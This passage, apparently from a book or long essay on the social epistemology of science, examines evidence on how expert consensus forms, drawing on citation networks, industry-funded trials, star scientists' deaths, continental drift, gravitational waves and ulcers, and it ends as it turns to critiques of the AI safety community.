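The religion question was probably easier to agree on because it was clearer. It asks only whether two things go together, while the immigration hypothesis is about cause and effect, so analysts have to decide which other differences between countries to control for. Hoogeveen and colleagues also asked a more complicated question, whether the relation depends on how normal and desirable people in a country consider religion to be, and only 65% of the teams found a positive effect with an interval that excluded zero. This fits Auspurg and Brüderl's explanation of the red-card study, although the two religion effects also differ in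 size, and a small effect is easier to miss.

The agreement on religion and well-being is good evidence that the result does not depend on who analyses the survey, but much weaker evidence that the two are actually related, because all 120 teams used the same answers from the same people. If religious people are more inclined to say in a survey that they are happy, whether or not they are, every team would have found the same misleading relation. Checking for that would take different data, such as reports from friends or spouses.

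## Publication records, sponsorship and the deaths of leading scientists

In many-analyst studies, nobody's career depended on the answer. Published papers record what scientists did when grants and reputations were at stake, often over several decades. But nobody controlled the conditions, so a pattern in the record usually has several possible causes. To rule some of them out, researchers have to look for cases where the true value of a measured quantity later became known, or where a leading scientist died early.

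### Dating a consensus from citations

The sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman wanted a way to tell, without asking experts, when a field had settled a question. Their method, described in *The Temporal Structure of Scientific Consensus Formation* (2010), treats the papers on a question as points in a network and links two papers when one cites the other. If the field is divided, the network should contain groups of papers that cite each other much more often than they cite the rest.

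Modularity measures how sharply a network divides in this way. For a network with $m$ links it is

$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

where $L_c$ is the number of links inside camp $c$ and $d_c$ counts the link ends attached to its papers. The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the camp. The second is the share that would fall there if papers with the same numbers of links had connected at random. Since nobody knows the camps in advance, a program searches for the division that makes $Q$ as large as possible.

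Suppose two equally large camps make 100 citations in all. If 90 of these stay within a camp, $Q = 2 \times (0.45 - 0.25) = 0.4$. If the camps start reading each other and only 60 do, $Q$ falls to 0.1. At 50, the number expected from random citing, it is zero. The maximum $Q$ is 0.5 for two camps and about 0.67 for three. *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?* reports that $Q$ fell from above 0.7 to below 0.4 during the 1990s and 2000s in research on the journal impact factor, a score for how often other papers cite a journal's articles. That research must therefore have had at least four groups at the start.

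Shwed and Bearman first tried their method on questions that scientists now regard as settled. For example, scientists agree that smoking causes cancer and that coffee doesn't. As consensus formed, the divisions mattered less and less to the structure of the whole network. They then applied the method to two live controversies, over mobile phones and cancer and over vaccines and autism. Their later article, *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, describes three patterns. Climate research moved in a spiral, in which answers quickly raised new questions in new areas. Smoking research in the 1950s went in circles around old questions. Research on vaccines and autism was flat. They attributed this to scientists answering irrelevant criticism from outside, so a loud public controversy need not mean that the scientists themselves are divided.

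That article was a reply to *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, in which Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012) objected that Shwed and Bearman counted every citation as friendly and treated a lack of citations as disagreement. If two camps cite each other more often to criticize each other, the network can look as though they are merging. Groups may also ignore each other simply because they study different things. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* found that modularity in two HIV/AIDS journals generally rose between 1988 and 2008, but dropped sharply when the journals began to label articles by something like discipline. Virologists and social scientists can cite each other less without disagreeing, and the new labels presumably did not change anyone's scientific views.

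Even when the method gives the right date, it does not show why scientists agreed. A fall in modularity could mean that evidence persuaded the losing camp, that its members retired, or that journals stopped accepting their papers. Other records are needed to tell these apart. In *Robust Science*, Shwed (2015) combined citation camps with a qualitative analysis to study scientists who collaborated with the tobacco industry in the 1970s.

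### A claim that spread by citation

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Steven Greenberg (2009) examined a claim about the muscle disease inclusion body myositis. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β-amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. At least 200 journal articles had described this as likely or established. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations they used to support their statements. He read the citations as well as counting them.

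The experimental evidence was much weaker than the number of papers suggests. Four influential papers reported the protein in patients' muscle fibres, but all four came from one laboratory, two of them probably described mostly the same data, and none gave proper counts of affected fibres. Six other papers weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28 and five or fewer in the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to this evidence, or about 50 each, while the six critical papers received about two each. Two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones, so the laboratory's prestige does not explain the difference.

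Greenberg sorted the distortions he found into several kinds.

| Distortion | What authors did | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Cited supportive data and ignored critical data | 94% of citations to the ten papers went to the four supportive ones |
| Diversion | Cited a paper as support when its data did not support the claim | 3 citations, which fed 7,848 later chains of citation |
| Amplification | Cited reviews and other papers with no data on the claim | 95% of all chains ran through four reviews by one research group |
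| Dead ends | Cited papers that did not address the point | 9 of 37 citations for the statement that β-amyloid appears before other damage |
| Abstracts passed off as papers | Cited short conference abstracts as if they were full articles | 17 citations in 7 papers |

He also found hypotheses that later papers presented as facts. One of the original papers had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it for the claim that the deposits come before the damage, with no new experiment in between. He found similar distortions in eight of the nine funded grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released to him, sometimes in the passages that justified the proposed work.

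A few of his numbers sound more dramatic than they are. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of citation chains supporting the claim grew 777-fold, to 220,553, while the number of supportive citations grew only sevenfold, to 636. Each new paper that cites a popular review adds a chain for every route leading out of that review, so the number of chains grows much faster than the number of people who believe the claim. The share of citations that went to each side is a better guide to what happened.

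Greenberg suggests that the field may have been in an information cascade. Many authors had probably never heard of the critical papers, since no review article mentioned them. This differs somewhat from the cascades in the models, where people see earlier choices but not the evidence, because here the contrary evidence was in print. To test the effect of bias, Greenberg simulated a network in which supportive statements also acknowledged the critical views available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked as authorities under the same kind of calculation that search engines use to rank web pages.

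This pattern can appear without anyone hiding results. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop recalls in *The psychology of experimental psychologists* that she used to cite three twin studies showing a strong genetic influence on children's language disorders. For a year or two she failed to mention a fourth with very different results, though she had worked with its authors and knew the findings well. She noticed the omission only when she checked the literature for a review. Greenberg adds that negative results give their own authors little more to write about. His data therefore establish that the literature was lopsided, but not how much ambition, forgetfulness or ordinary trust in reviews contributed.

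He did no experiments on the disease, so the claim could still be true. He also chose the case himself and judged what each citation meant, although a colleague checked 17% of the papers, including all those with primary data.

Others have found similar patterns elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a citation network around 51 studies of surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Authors who believed in the operation cited each other freely, while a paper that questioned its effectiveness received two citations. In 2025, *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traced a claim about food through 764 documents and a claim about water through 2,926, and counted the citation chains that ended in a document that did not make the claim or gave no source for it. All of these are individual cases, and none shows what share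 of accepted claims is so poorly supported.

### Physical constants and the speed of light

A lopsided literature may still have reached the right answer. The physical constants allow a stricter test because physicists publish each value with its uncertainty, and later measurements, often far more precise, show how far off the earlier values were. The consensus on these values is also explicit, since expert committees recommend values for everyone to use and replace them from time to time, as in *The 1986 CODATA Recommended Values Of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (Cohen and Taylor, 1987).

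In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) examined historical measurements and recommended values and found that the stated uncertainties were consistently too small. They compared this with the overconfidence psychologists find when they ask people how sure they are of their judgements.

For example, the consensus value for the speed of light became less accurate between 1929 and 1941, while its stated uncertainty stayed the same. In 1929 the American physicist Raymond Birge, who compiled the standard lists of constants, recommended 299,796 kilometres per second, give or take 4. Several measurements in the 1930s were lower, including 299,774 from an experiment that Albert Michelson had begun before his death, and in 1941 Birge recommended 299,776, with the same uncertainty. From the late 1940s new methods gave about 299,792, and since 1983 the speed has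 been 299,792.458 by definition. The 1929 value was wrong by 3.5 and the 1941 value by 16.5, more than four times its stated uncertainty. Even if "give or take 4" meant only a range with a 50% chance of containing the true value, an error that large should occur less than once in a hundred attempts.

Physicists have a standard check for uncertainties of this kind, the Birge ratio, which compares the scatter of $n$ measurements with the scatter that their stated uncertainties $\sigma_i$ predict:

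$$R = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(x_i-\bar{x})^2}{\sigma_i^2}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is their weighted average. A ratio well above 1 suggests that laboratories have understated their errors. But if all the measurements are too low by the same 16 kilometres per second, they can still agree with each other and give a ratio near 1. In *Systematic errors in physical constants*, the statistician W. J. Youden (1961) noted that a laboratory often bases its stated error on its own repeated observations. Repetition reveals random variation, but not a flaw in the apparatus that shifts every observation equally.

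Successive values can also stay close together because physicists check surprising results harder than expected ones. Suppose the true value is 100, the accepted value is 90, and each laboratory's result has a standard error of 10. A laboratory whose first result falls within 10 of the accepted value publishes it. Otherwise it takes the apparatus apart, measures again and publishes the second result, whatever it is. The published values will average about 3.4 below the true value, and adding more laboratories will not remove the error, although nobody has reported anything false. Dawson and colleagues saw the same unequal scrutiny in students asked to test claims they liked and claims they disliked.

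Unequal scrutiny may explain why several measurements of the speed of light in the 1930s agreed on a low value, but a flaw in a shared technique could also explain it, since several of them used the same kind of electrically controlled shutter, a Kerr cell. The published numbers are not enough to determine which explanation is right. Some physicists now guard against unequal scrutiny by hiding the final number from themselves until they have finished checking their work, much as Celniker's blind raters judged a method before they learned its result. Particle physicists also require a margin of five standard deviations before they claim a discovery, because many weaker results failed to hold up.

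### Studies paid for by companies

A drug company has an obvious reason to want its drug to work. Researchers can look for the effect of this motive by comparing the studies that the company funds with those that others fund. The main summary of these comparisons is a review for Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical evidence. The latest edition, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh, Joel Lexchin and colleagues, included 75 papers that had compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies.

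| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

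A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if half of the other studies favour a product, about 64% of industry studies do. In the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017), Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, calls this "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases results and conclusions. But the review rates the quality of the evidence as only moderate for effectiveness, low for conclusions and very low for harms.

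The review gives stronger evidence that the difference exists than it does for any one explanation. Companies can get favourable results without biasing any analysis, because they choose which trials to run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest trial of a new drug favours it 80% of the time against a placebo and 40% of the time against the best existing drug. A public funder runs 40 trials against placebo and 60 against the existing drug, and gets 56 favourable results. A company runs 80 against placebo and 20 against the existing drug, and gets 72. The company gets 1.29 times as many favourable results, close to the ratio in the review, even though every trial is accurate. Its trials mislead only readers who want to know whether the new drug is better than the existing one. Sponsors may also run more trials of drugs that already look promising, which could raise the ratio without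 misleading anyone.

Trials that compare two companies' drugs are informative about sponsorship because the two drugs cannot each be better than the other. In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed industry-funded trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs and found that 90% favored the sponsor's drug, so which of two drugs looked better often depended on who had paid for the trial. A preference for testing promising drugs cannot easily explain this, but the choice of dose or patients can. Heres and colleagues listed both as possible sources of bias, along with the statistics and the wording of the findings.

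The last row of the table is the review's best evidence of biased interpretation. It compares each study's conclusions with its own results, so the choice of question or comparator cannot easily explain a mismatch. Industry studies were less likely to have conclusions that matched their results, although this comes from only six papers and the confidence interval nearly reaches 1. Careless methods don't explain much of why sponsored studies are more favourable. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how studies randomised patients, concealed the assignment, followed patients up or selected outcomes to report, and industry studies did better on blinding. The usual quality checks would therefore miss most of whatever makes sponsored studies more favourable. They also don't cover trials that a company never publishes, and withholding those trials would work like the selective sharing of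 real results in the propagandist model.

Sponsored studies may be favourable 1.27 times as often as independent ones, but that risk ratio alone isn't enough to determine how much a reader should discount a favourable sponsored study. Suppose that half of drugs work, and that independent studies favour 60% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. A favourable independent result then multiplies the odds that a drug works by 3. If sponsorship raises both rates by 27%, to about 76% and 25%, a favourable sponsored result also multiplies the odds by 3. But if all the extra favourable results come from drugs that don't work, the rates become 60% and about 42%, and a favourable sponsored result multiplies the odds by only 1.4. The risk ratio is 1.27 in both cases. Applying it to other fields would also require further evidence, whether the funder is a technology company paying for AI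 research or a philanthropist paying for work on AI safety.

### When a leading scientist dies early

Nobody assigns sponsors to studies at random, but it is more or less a matter of chance which of several similar fields lose a leading scientist to an early death. Max Planck claimed that a new scientific truth gains acceptance when its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. Earlier studies of whether older scientists resist revolutionary ideas had given this claim little support. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested it on ordinary biomedical research, where no single discovery is so compelling that everyone has to accept it.

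"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" covers 452 scientists, from a list of 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their average age at death was 61. An algorithm compared keywords, titles and abstracts to find papers on the same subject as each paper a scientist had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. Each resulting set of papers counted as one small subfield, regardless of who had written or cited them. There were 3,076 subfields.

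Comparison subfields were built in the same way from the papers of stars who had not died. Each comparison paper came from the same journal and year as the dead star's paper, had about as many authors and citations, and had a star of similar age as its last author. Before the deaths, activity followed the same course in both groups of subfields. The effect of a death is the change in the dead star's subfields minus the change in the comparison subfields.

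After a death, the star's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield relative to the comparison group, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more (95% confidence interval about 3% to 15%). Both effects grew over the years. Co-authors had written only about a ninth of the papers, so total output rose by about 5% relative to the comparison group, though that increase could be due to chance. Output was falling in both groups by then, but more slowly in the subfields that had lost a star.

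Most of the additional papers came from people who had hardly published in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established rivals. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on different literature. Papers citing no work from the subfield increased by about 14%, while those citing at least some did not increase. The newcomers' papers were also unusually successful, and the number in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%.

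Azoulay and colleagues considered whether the stars had kept outsiders away by controlling funding and journals. Only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH funding panel in the five years before they died, and another three had edited journals, far too few to account for the effect. Azoulay and colleagues instead favour deterrence, in which outsiders see a dominant figure in a field and decide to work on something else. Outsiders' papers increased by about 13% after the deaths of more frequently cited stars, compared with 4% for less cited stars. The increase was about 18% for stars with above-average funding and 1% for those with below-average funding.

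A star's collaborators may keep some control over a subfield after the star dies. Where few of them sat on funding panels, the number of papers by outsiders rose by about 14%. Where more of them did, it fell by about 8%, but the interval around that estimate runs from a fall of 23% to a rise of 11%. Subfields that were close-knit, or whose papers closely resembled each other, also attracted fewer newcomers, though these differences could be due to chance. Even if the deaths are random, stars' connections are not, and Azoulay and colleagues warn that all such comparisons are correlations.

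An outsider may be deterred because she expects hostile referees, or because she expects a faster and richer laboratory to solve the problem first. The second is a sensible division of labour of the kind Kitcher described, and it would not suppress any evidence. A third possibility is that a star's death frees grant money for other people. The difference between well-funded and poorly funded stars fits this explanation as well as it fits intimidation. On a rough calculation from the published standard errors, this is the only difference by eminence that is clearly larger than chance would produce. Outsiders did receive more NIH grants after a star's death, but this would be expected under any of the three explanations, because people who enter a field need money to work in it.

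Azoulay and colleagues counted papers rather than measuring beliefs, and they found little sign that the newcomers' work overturned what was already accepted. The study therefore does not show that the stars were wrong or that opinion in their fields changed after they died, and Planck's claim about truth remains largely untested. The deaths do reveal a selection effect. While a star was alive, scientists who would have brought other ideas to the subject were working elsewhere, so those who remained may have agreed with one another more than everyone competent to judge the subject would have. The effect may be weaker or stronger in other disciplines, because life scientists mostly work in small, fairly separate subfields, while particle physicists work in huge teams and pure mathematicians in very small ones.

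## Historical case studies of scientific disputes

Historians can use counts of papers and citations to date a change of opinion, but the counts rarely show why anyone changed their mind. To find out why, historians read letters, lectures and referee reports, and sometimes interview the scientists. Three disputes come up especially often in arguments about expert consensus. Most specialists at first rejected continental drift and the bacterial theory of ulcers, both of which turned out to be right. In the third dispute, physicists rejected a claimed detection of gravitational waves that was almost certainly wrong.

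### Why American geologists rejected continental drift

Most nineteenth-century geologists thought that mountains formed because the Earth wrinkled as it cooled and shrank. By the early twentieth century, two findings had cast doubt on this theory. Rock layers in the Alps and the Appalachians had buckled by hundreds of miles, far more than cooling could explain, and physicists had found that radioactivity heats the Earth from inside. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener argued that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had drifted apart. This explained why distant continents share fossils and rock formations, and why some carry traces of climates that don't suit their present latitudes.

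Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, says the common textbook explanation that geologists rejected drift because nobody knew what could move a continent is false. The Irish geologist John Joly proposed that radioactive heat periodically melted the layer beneath the continents. Arthur Holmes, in Britain, proposed that the heat drives slow currents in that layer, which rise under mid-ocean ridges, sink at ocean trenches and carry the continents along. Many geologists thought Holmes had found the cause, and modern geologists largely agree with him, but most American geologists remained hostile to drift. Solomon, in *It Isn't The Thought That Counts*, gives more weight to the lack of a known cause, because Wegener had proposed that rigid continents moved through the ocean floor, which seemed physically impossible.

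Oreskes attributes American geologists' hostility to continental drift to commitments they held before they heard of Wegener. They believed that a good geologist collects observations and weighs several hypotheses, whereas Wegener seemed to have started with his theory and then looked for support. Many associated their own method with democracy and found his work autocratic. They also held that geologists should interpret the past by what they can observe today, and they used fossil animals to work out past climates. Drift threatened this practice because, if the continents had been arranged differently, a continent in the tropics might not have had tropical animals.

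A more technical commitment concerned how mountains float on denser rock. John Pratt had suggested that they stand high because the crust beneath them is lighter, and George Airy that they do so because it is thicker. The American surveyors John Hayford and William Bowie used Pratt's version to predict the effects on gravity across the United States very precisely. Drifting continents would squeeze and thicken the crust, which fits Airy's version, so drift seemed to contradict the method Hayford and Bowie had used successfully.

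This last reason has little to do with motivated reasoning. A geologist who had seen Pratt's version succeed repeatedly had some grounds for considering drift unlikely from the start. But the Americans were less careful with ideas that suited them. In 1933 Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis proposed that narrow land bridges had once connected the continents and later sunk, which would explain the shared fossils. The fossils were the only evidence for the bridges, yet American geologists widely accepted the idea. According to Mountain Mystery's *100 Years of Drift* (2016), Willis called drift a fairy tale.

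Other accounts put less weight on method. *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*, from the American science-education organisation NCSE, notes that few North American geologists did research on the Southern Hemisphere. Solomon also notes that supporters of drift tended to have done fieldwork there, so the two camps partly differed in what they had seen. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes historians' claim that a 1926 symposium of petroleum geologists turned Americans against Wegener. It argues that Americans had already discussed drift extensively, and that the symposium's papers did not justify rejecting it.

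### The evidence that changed geologists' minds

Volcanic rocks record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as they cool. In the 1950s, British geophysicists found old rocks whose magnetism did not point to the present magnetic poles, so either the poles or the continents had moved. If only the poles had moved, rocks of the same age would point to the same old pole on every continent. By the late 1950s, measurements from India and Australia suggested that they pointed to different ones.

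The American geologist Harry Hess then revived Holmes's idea of currents and proposed that sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. Geophysicists had also shown that the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time. Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews, and independently Lawrence Morley, realised that a spreading sea floor should have parallel magnetic stripes, in the same order on both sides of a ridge. The field last reversed about 780,000 years ago, so if the floor moves away from a ridge at 2 centimetres a year on each side, the first stripe should end about 15.6 kilometres from the ridge in both directions. The US Navy had already paid for large surveys of the sea floor, and by 1966 the data had confirmed the predicted pattern, which would not be expected if the sea floor had never moved.

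By 1968 geophysicists had combined these results into plate tectonics. This happened well before the older generation had died out, contrary to what Planck would have expected. *Predictive Networks and the Plate Tectonics Revolution* attributes the quick acceptance to the theory's successful predictions.

According to Solomon, specialists in rock magnetism tended to accept continental drift first, followed by oceanographers, seismologists, stratigraphers (who study rock layers) and finally geologists who worked on the continents. Several scientists, including Maurice Ewing and Xavier Le Pichon, resisted the theory because their own results at first seemed to contradict it. The geophysicist John Milsom, a critic of Oreskes's history, stresses that very few geologists studied the oceans just after the war. He adds that Vladimir Beloussov, who dominated Russian geology, tolerated no dissent,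 and that some of the fiercest opponents of plate tectonics were Russian.

### Solomon's tally of influences

Solomon uses such histories to judge whether a whole community, rather than each scientist in it, weighed its options well. Her account of drift includes influences of both the kinds she distinguishes, empirical and non-empirical:

| Influence | Period | Favoured | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
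| Fieldwork in the Southern Hemisphere | Before 1960 | Drift | Empirical |
| Personal influence, such as a lecture that impressed Holmes | Before 1960 | Drift | Non-empirical |
| Loyalty to a gradualist tradition | Before 1960 | Fixed continents | Non-empirical |
| Prestige of the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys | Before 1960 | Fixed continents | Non-empirical |
| Striking new data, often one's own | 1960s | Drift | Empirical |
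| Peer pressure and authority | 1960s | Drift | Non-empirical |

Rolin and Wray (2008), in *Social Empiricism and Science Policy*, explain that Solomon wants the non-empirical influences to be equally strong for every theory with some success. She thinks the division over continental drift was useful before 1960. Holmes's 1944 textbook argued for drift, and many of the young British scientists who later developed plate tectonics learned geology from it. In the 1960s, peer pressure favoured drift, but Solomon still approves of the consensus. By then drift had successes in every specialty, so geologists who overrated the evidence from their own specialty all reached the same conclusion.

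A list of this kind leaves the strength of each influence to the historian's judgement. Rolin and Wray also doubt that the funding bodies Solomon wants to advise could identify the influences, some of which are unconscious. Oreskes objected in *The devil is in the (historical) details* (2008) that arguably no theory, including plate tectonics, has ever met Solomon's standard of having all the empirical successes. Wesloh points out in a seminar presentation on the dispute, also titled *The Devil is in the (Historical) Details*, that in 1994 Solomon had asked only for greater empirical success. Plate tectonics easily meets that weaker standard, but so would many of the consensuses Solomon considers premature.

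### Weber's gravitational waves

In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's general relativity predicts. His detectors were aluminium bars weighing more than a tonne. A passing wave should make them ring very slightly, but heat makes them ring too, so Weber looked for moments when two distant bars rang together. To estimate how often this would happen by chance, he shifted one bar's record in time relative to the other's, which removes real coincidences and leaves only accidental ones. He found more coincidences without the shift than with it. Other groups built similar detectors and found no excess, and by 1975 physicists had largely agreed that Weber's claim was unsubstantiated.

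The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the physicists during the dispute and argued that the failed replications could not have settled it. Someone who copies a laser knows that it works when it produces a beam, but nobody knew what a working gravitational-wave detector should show. A good detector would find strong waves if they were reaching the Earth and nothing if they were not, but physicists needed a good detector to learn which was true. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. In his view, physicists escaped it by social negotiation, in which they also judged each other's reputations, personalities and institutions. In keeping with the symmetry principle, he did not use the absence of strong waves to explain why physicists stopped believing in them.

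Experimenters usually check an instrument by calibrating it with a known signal. Weber's critics gave their bars electrostatic pulses of known energy, and their analysis method detected the pulses better than Weber's did. Weber replied that real gravitational waves might have a different shape. Collins concluded that calibration worked only because Weber accepted the pulses as a fair substitute for the waves, and that Weber could have defended his results longer by refusing to accept them.

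In *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, the physicist and historian Allan Franklin (1999) rejected Collins's sceptical view of experimental evidence. Perovic (2017) explains in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* that Franklin regards calibration as a reasonable way to validate results independently of how anyone interprets them. Besides calibration, Franklin pointed out that critics had tried Weber's method of analysis on their own data and still found nothing. One of them also discovered a programming error that had created nearly all the coincidences on one of Weber's tapes.

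The most damaging check was of an excess of coincidences Weber reported between his bar and another group's. He thought the records were simultaneous, but the groups had set their clocks to different time zones, so the data he compared were four hours apart. A gravitational wave would travel between the bars in a few thousandths of a second, so the excess had to come from chance or the analysis.

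This check does not depend on whether gravitational waves exist or on what a good detector should show, so Franklin has the better argument on this point. The check discredited Weber's way of finding coincidences, though it did not prove that his critics' detectors worked. Collins is right that Weber could always have found another reply, but that doesn't show that negotiation, rather than the errors, persuaded everyone else. In 2015, much more sensitive detectors finally recorded a gravitational wave, one far too weak for Weber's bars to detect.

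### The ulcer story and the record

In popular accounts, doctors suppressed the discovery that bacteria cause stomach ulcers because they did not want to hear it. Weintraub (2010), in *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth*, tells the story roughly this way. The campaign site GMWatch's *Nobel for stomach ulcer discovery raises questions* (2005) emphasises how much money the makers of antacids stood to lose. The story has also become exaggerated in retelling. Kao (2000), in *Barry Marshall, MD, and Robin Warren, MD*, writes that Marshall gave himself ulcers by swallowing the bacteria, but Thagard (1997), in *Ulcers and Bacteria I*, records only gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining.

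Marshall did face some resistance. In 1983 an Australian gastroenterology meeting accepted 59 of 67 submissions but rejected his. Martin Blaser, an infectious-disease specialist, heard Marshall speak that year and thought he was a madman. But the evidence was still thin. Marshall and Warren had examined 100 patients and found the bacteria in all 13 who had duodenal ulcers, which did not show whether the bacteria caused ulcers or just accompanied them. Most infected people never get an ulcer. Walter Peterson, one of the sceptics, later told Good Morning America that Marshall "came across as a zealot" and called his opponents the "Acid Mafia".

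Opinion changed as trial results came in. In a trial that Marshall and colleagues published in 1988, ulcers returned within a year in 84% of patients who still had the bacteria and 21% of those who did not. Critics replied that the bismuth in the treatment might have healed the ulcers by protecting the stomach lining. In a 1993 trial, Austrian researchers left out the bismuth. Thagard reports that ulcers recurred in 2% of their patients who received antibiotics with an acid-reducing drug and 85% of those who received only the acid-reducing drug. In February 1994, about a year after the Austrian trial and ten years after Marshall and Warren's main paper, a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients.

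Many of the people who changed their minds had no stake in the acid theory. Thagard (1997), in *Ulcers and Bacteria II*, reports that microbiologists took the bacterial theory seriously before gastroenterologists did. Blaser became a leading researcher on the bacteria, and David Forman, a cancer researcher who had set out to disprove the theory, ended up supporting it. Thagard also found no resistance from drug companies, and Pfizer helped fund the 1988 trial. The lack of a commercial incentive may still have slowed research, because no company owned the generic antibiotics and none had much reason to pay for trials of them. In 1995 the physician John Graham still argued that the bacteria only accompanied ulcers and did not cause them, and in 1996 many doctors were still prescribing antacids.

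Hardly anyone was studying bacteria as a cause of peptic ulcers before Eddy Palmer's 1954 study, so the study probably did not cause researchers to abandon the theory, although it is usually blamed for doing so. Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no stomach bacteria because he used an unsuitable stain. Zollman used the study as an example of how widely shared but misleading results can lead a community astray. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a related term.

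Radomski and colleagues trace the usual account of the ulcer dispute mainly to Warren and Marshall themselves. They found that many researchers in the 1940s and 1950s blamed several causes at once, including stress. Those researchers also had reasons to neglect bacteria, since cutting a nerve that controls acid secretion relieved ulcers and earlier claims about bacteria had failed to replicate. However, the neglect may have delayed recognition of the bacterial cause. According to Science-Based Medicine, the Greek physician John Lykoudis may have discovered it more than 25 years before Marshall and Warren.

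### The disputes nobody writes about

Historians do not choose cases at random. Radomski and colleagues consider it rare for a whole community to abandon or ignore a better theory, and their most prominent examples are continental drift, ulcers and Mendelian genetics. Suppose scientists reject 1,000 claims, 20 of which are true, and historians write about 10 of the true claims and 5 of the false ones. Two-thirds of the rejected claims in the history books would be true, compared with 2% of all rejected claims.

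Nobody has counted the dissenters who were wrong. In the early twentieth century, Edward Rosenow argued that bacteria from infected teeth and tonsils caused ulcers, and he recommended surgery to remove the sources of infection. Other researchers could not replicate his findings. Like Weber, he might have been celebrated for his independence if he had been right. A sceptic who compares herself to Marshall should therefore ask how many dissenters in her position were wrong, as Rosenow was.

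Hindsight also affects how historians describe scientists. Holmes and Jeffreys both defended their positions on drift for decades. Corneliussen, in *Plate tectonics holds lessons for today's debates about human-induced climate change*, reports that Oreskes presents Jeffreys as a cautionary example because his view did not change as contrary evidence mounted. An observer in 1935 could not easily have told which of the two was stubborn. Solomon wants funders to support scientifically productive dissent, but Wesloh similarly objects that it may be possible to recognise such dissent only afterwards.

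Comparing how different groups responded to the same question avoids part of this problem. The truth about continental drift was the same for American and European geologists, so it cannot explain why they responded differently. The same is true of microbiologists and gastroenterologists in the ulcer dispute. But these groups differed in training, experience and professional interests, and a single dispute rarely provides enough comparisons to separate the effects of these differences.

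## The claim that concern about AI risk is socially produced

Historians can say who was right about continental drift and ulcers. Nobody can yet say who is right about AI risk, and many critics of the people who worry about it have turned from their arguments to the community they belong to. An early example is Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021). It linked the concern to longtermism, the view that protecting the very long-term future is a moral priority. It also pointed to the large sums that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Elon Musk had given to the Oxford institute of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work inspired the view. Critics have since made at least five separate claims:

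- People join the AI safety community because they already agree with it.
- A few funders pay for much of the work.
- Newcomers defer to a handful of thinkers.
- Members assess each other's work on their own forums and through their own prizes, and seldom submit it to outsiders.
- AI companies gain from the warnings, which advertise how powerful their products are or invite rules that burden their rivals.

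Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. For instance, the claim about companies could be true even if every worried researcher had reasoned perfectly.

Critics such as Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres offer a more sweeping explanation, arguing that AI safety grew out of a bundle of seven ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they connect to eugenics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) repeats the argument and describes the community as insular and mostly built outside universities. But in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Torres also says that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic came out of the same movement. If the same ideas led some people to build advanced AI and others to fear it, those ideas may explain why both groups talk about it, but not why one of them expects a catastrophe. Gleiberman,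 in *Effective Altruism*, tries to explain this difference by arguing that the movement's leaders and funders deliberately recast transhumanism as the prevention of risk. Such a strategy would not explain why newcomers who knew nothing of it found the arguments convincing.

### Ahmed and colleagues' study of the community

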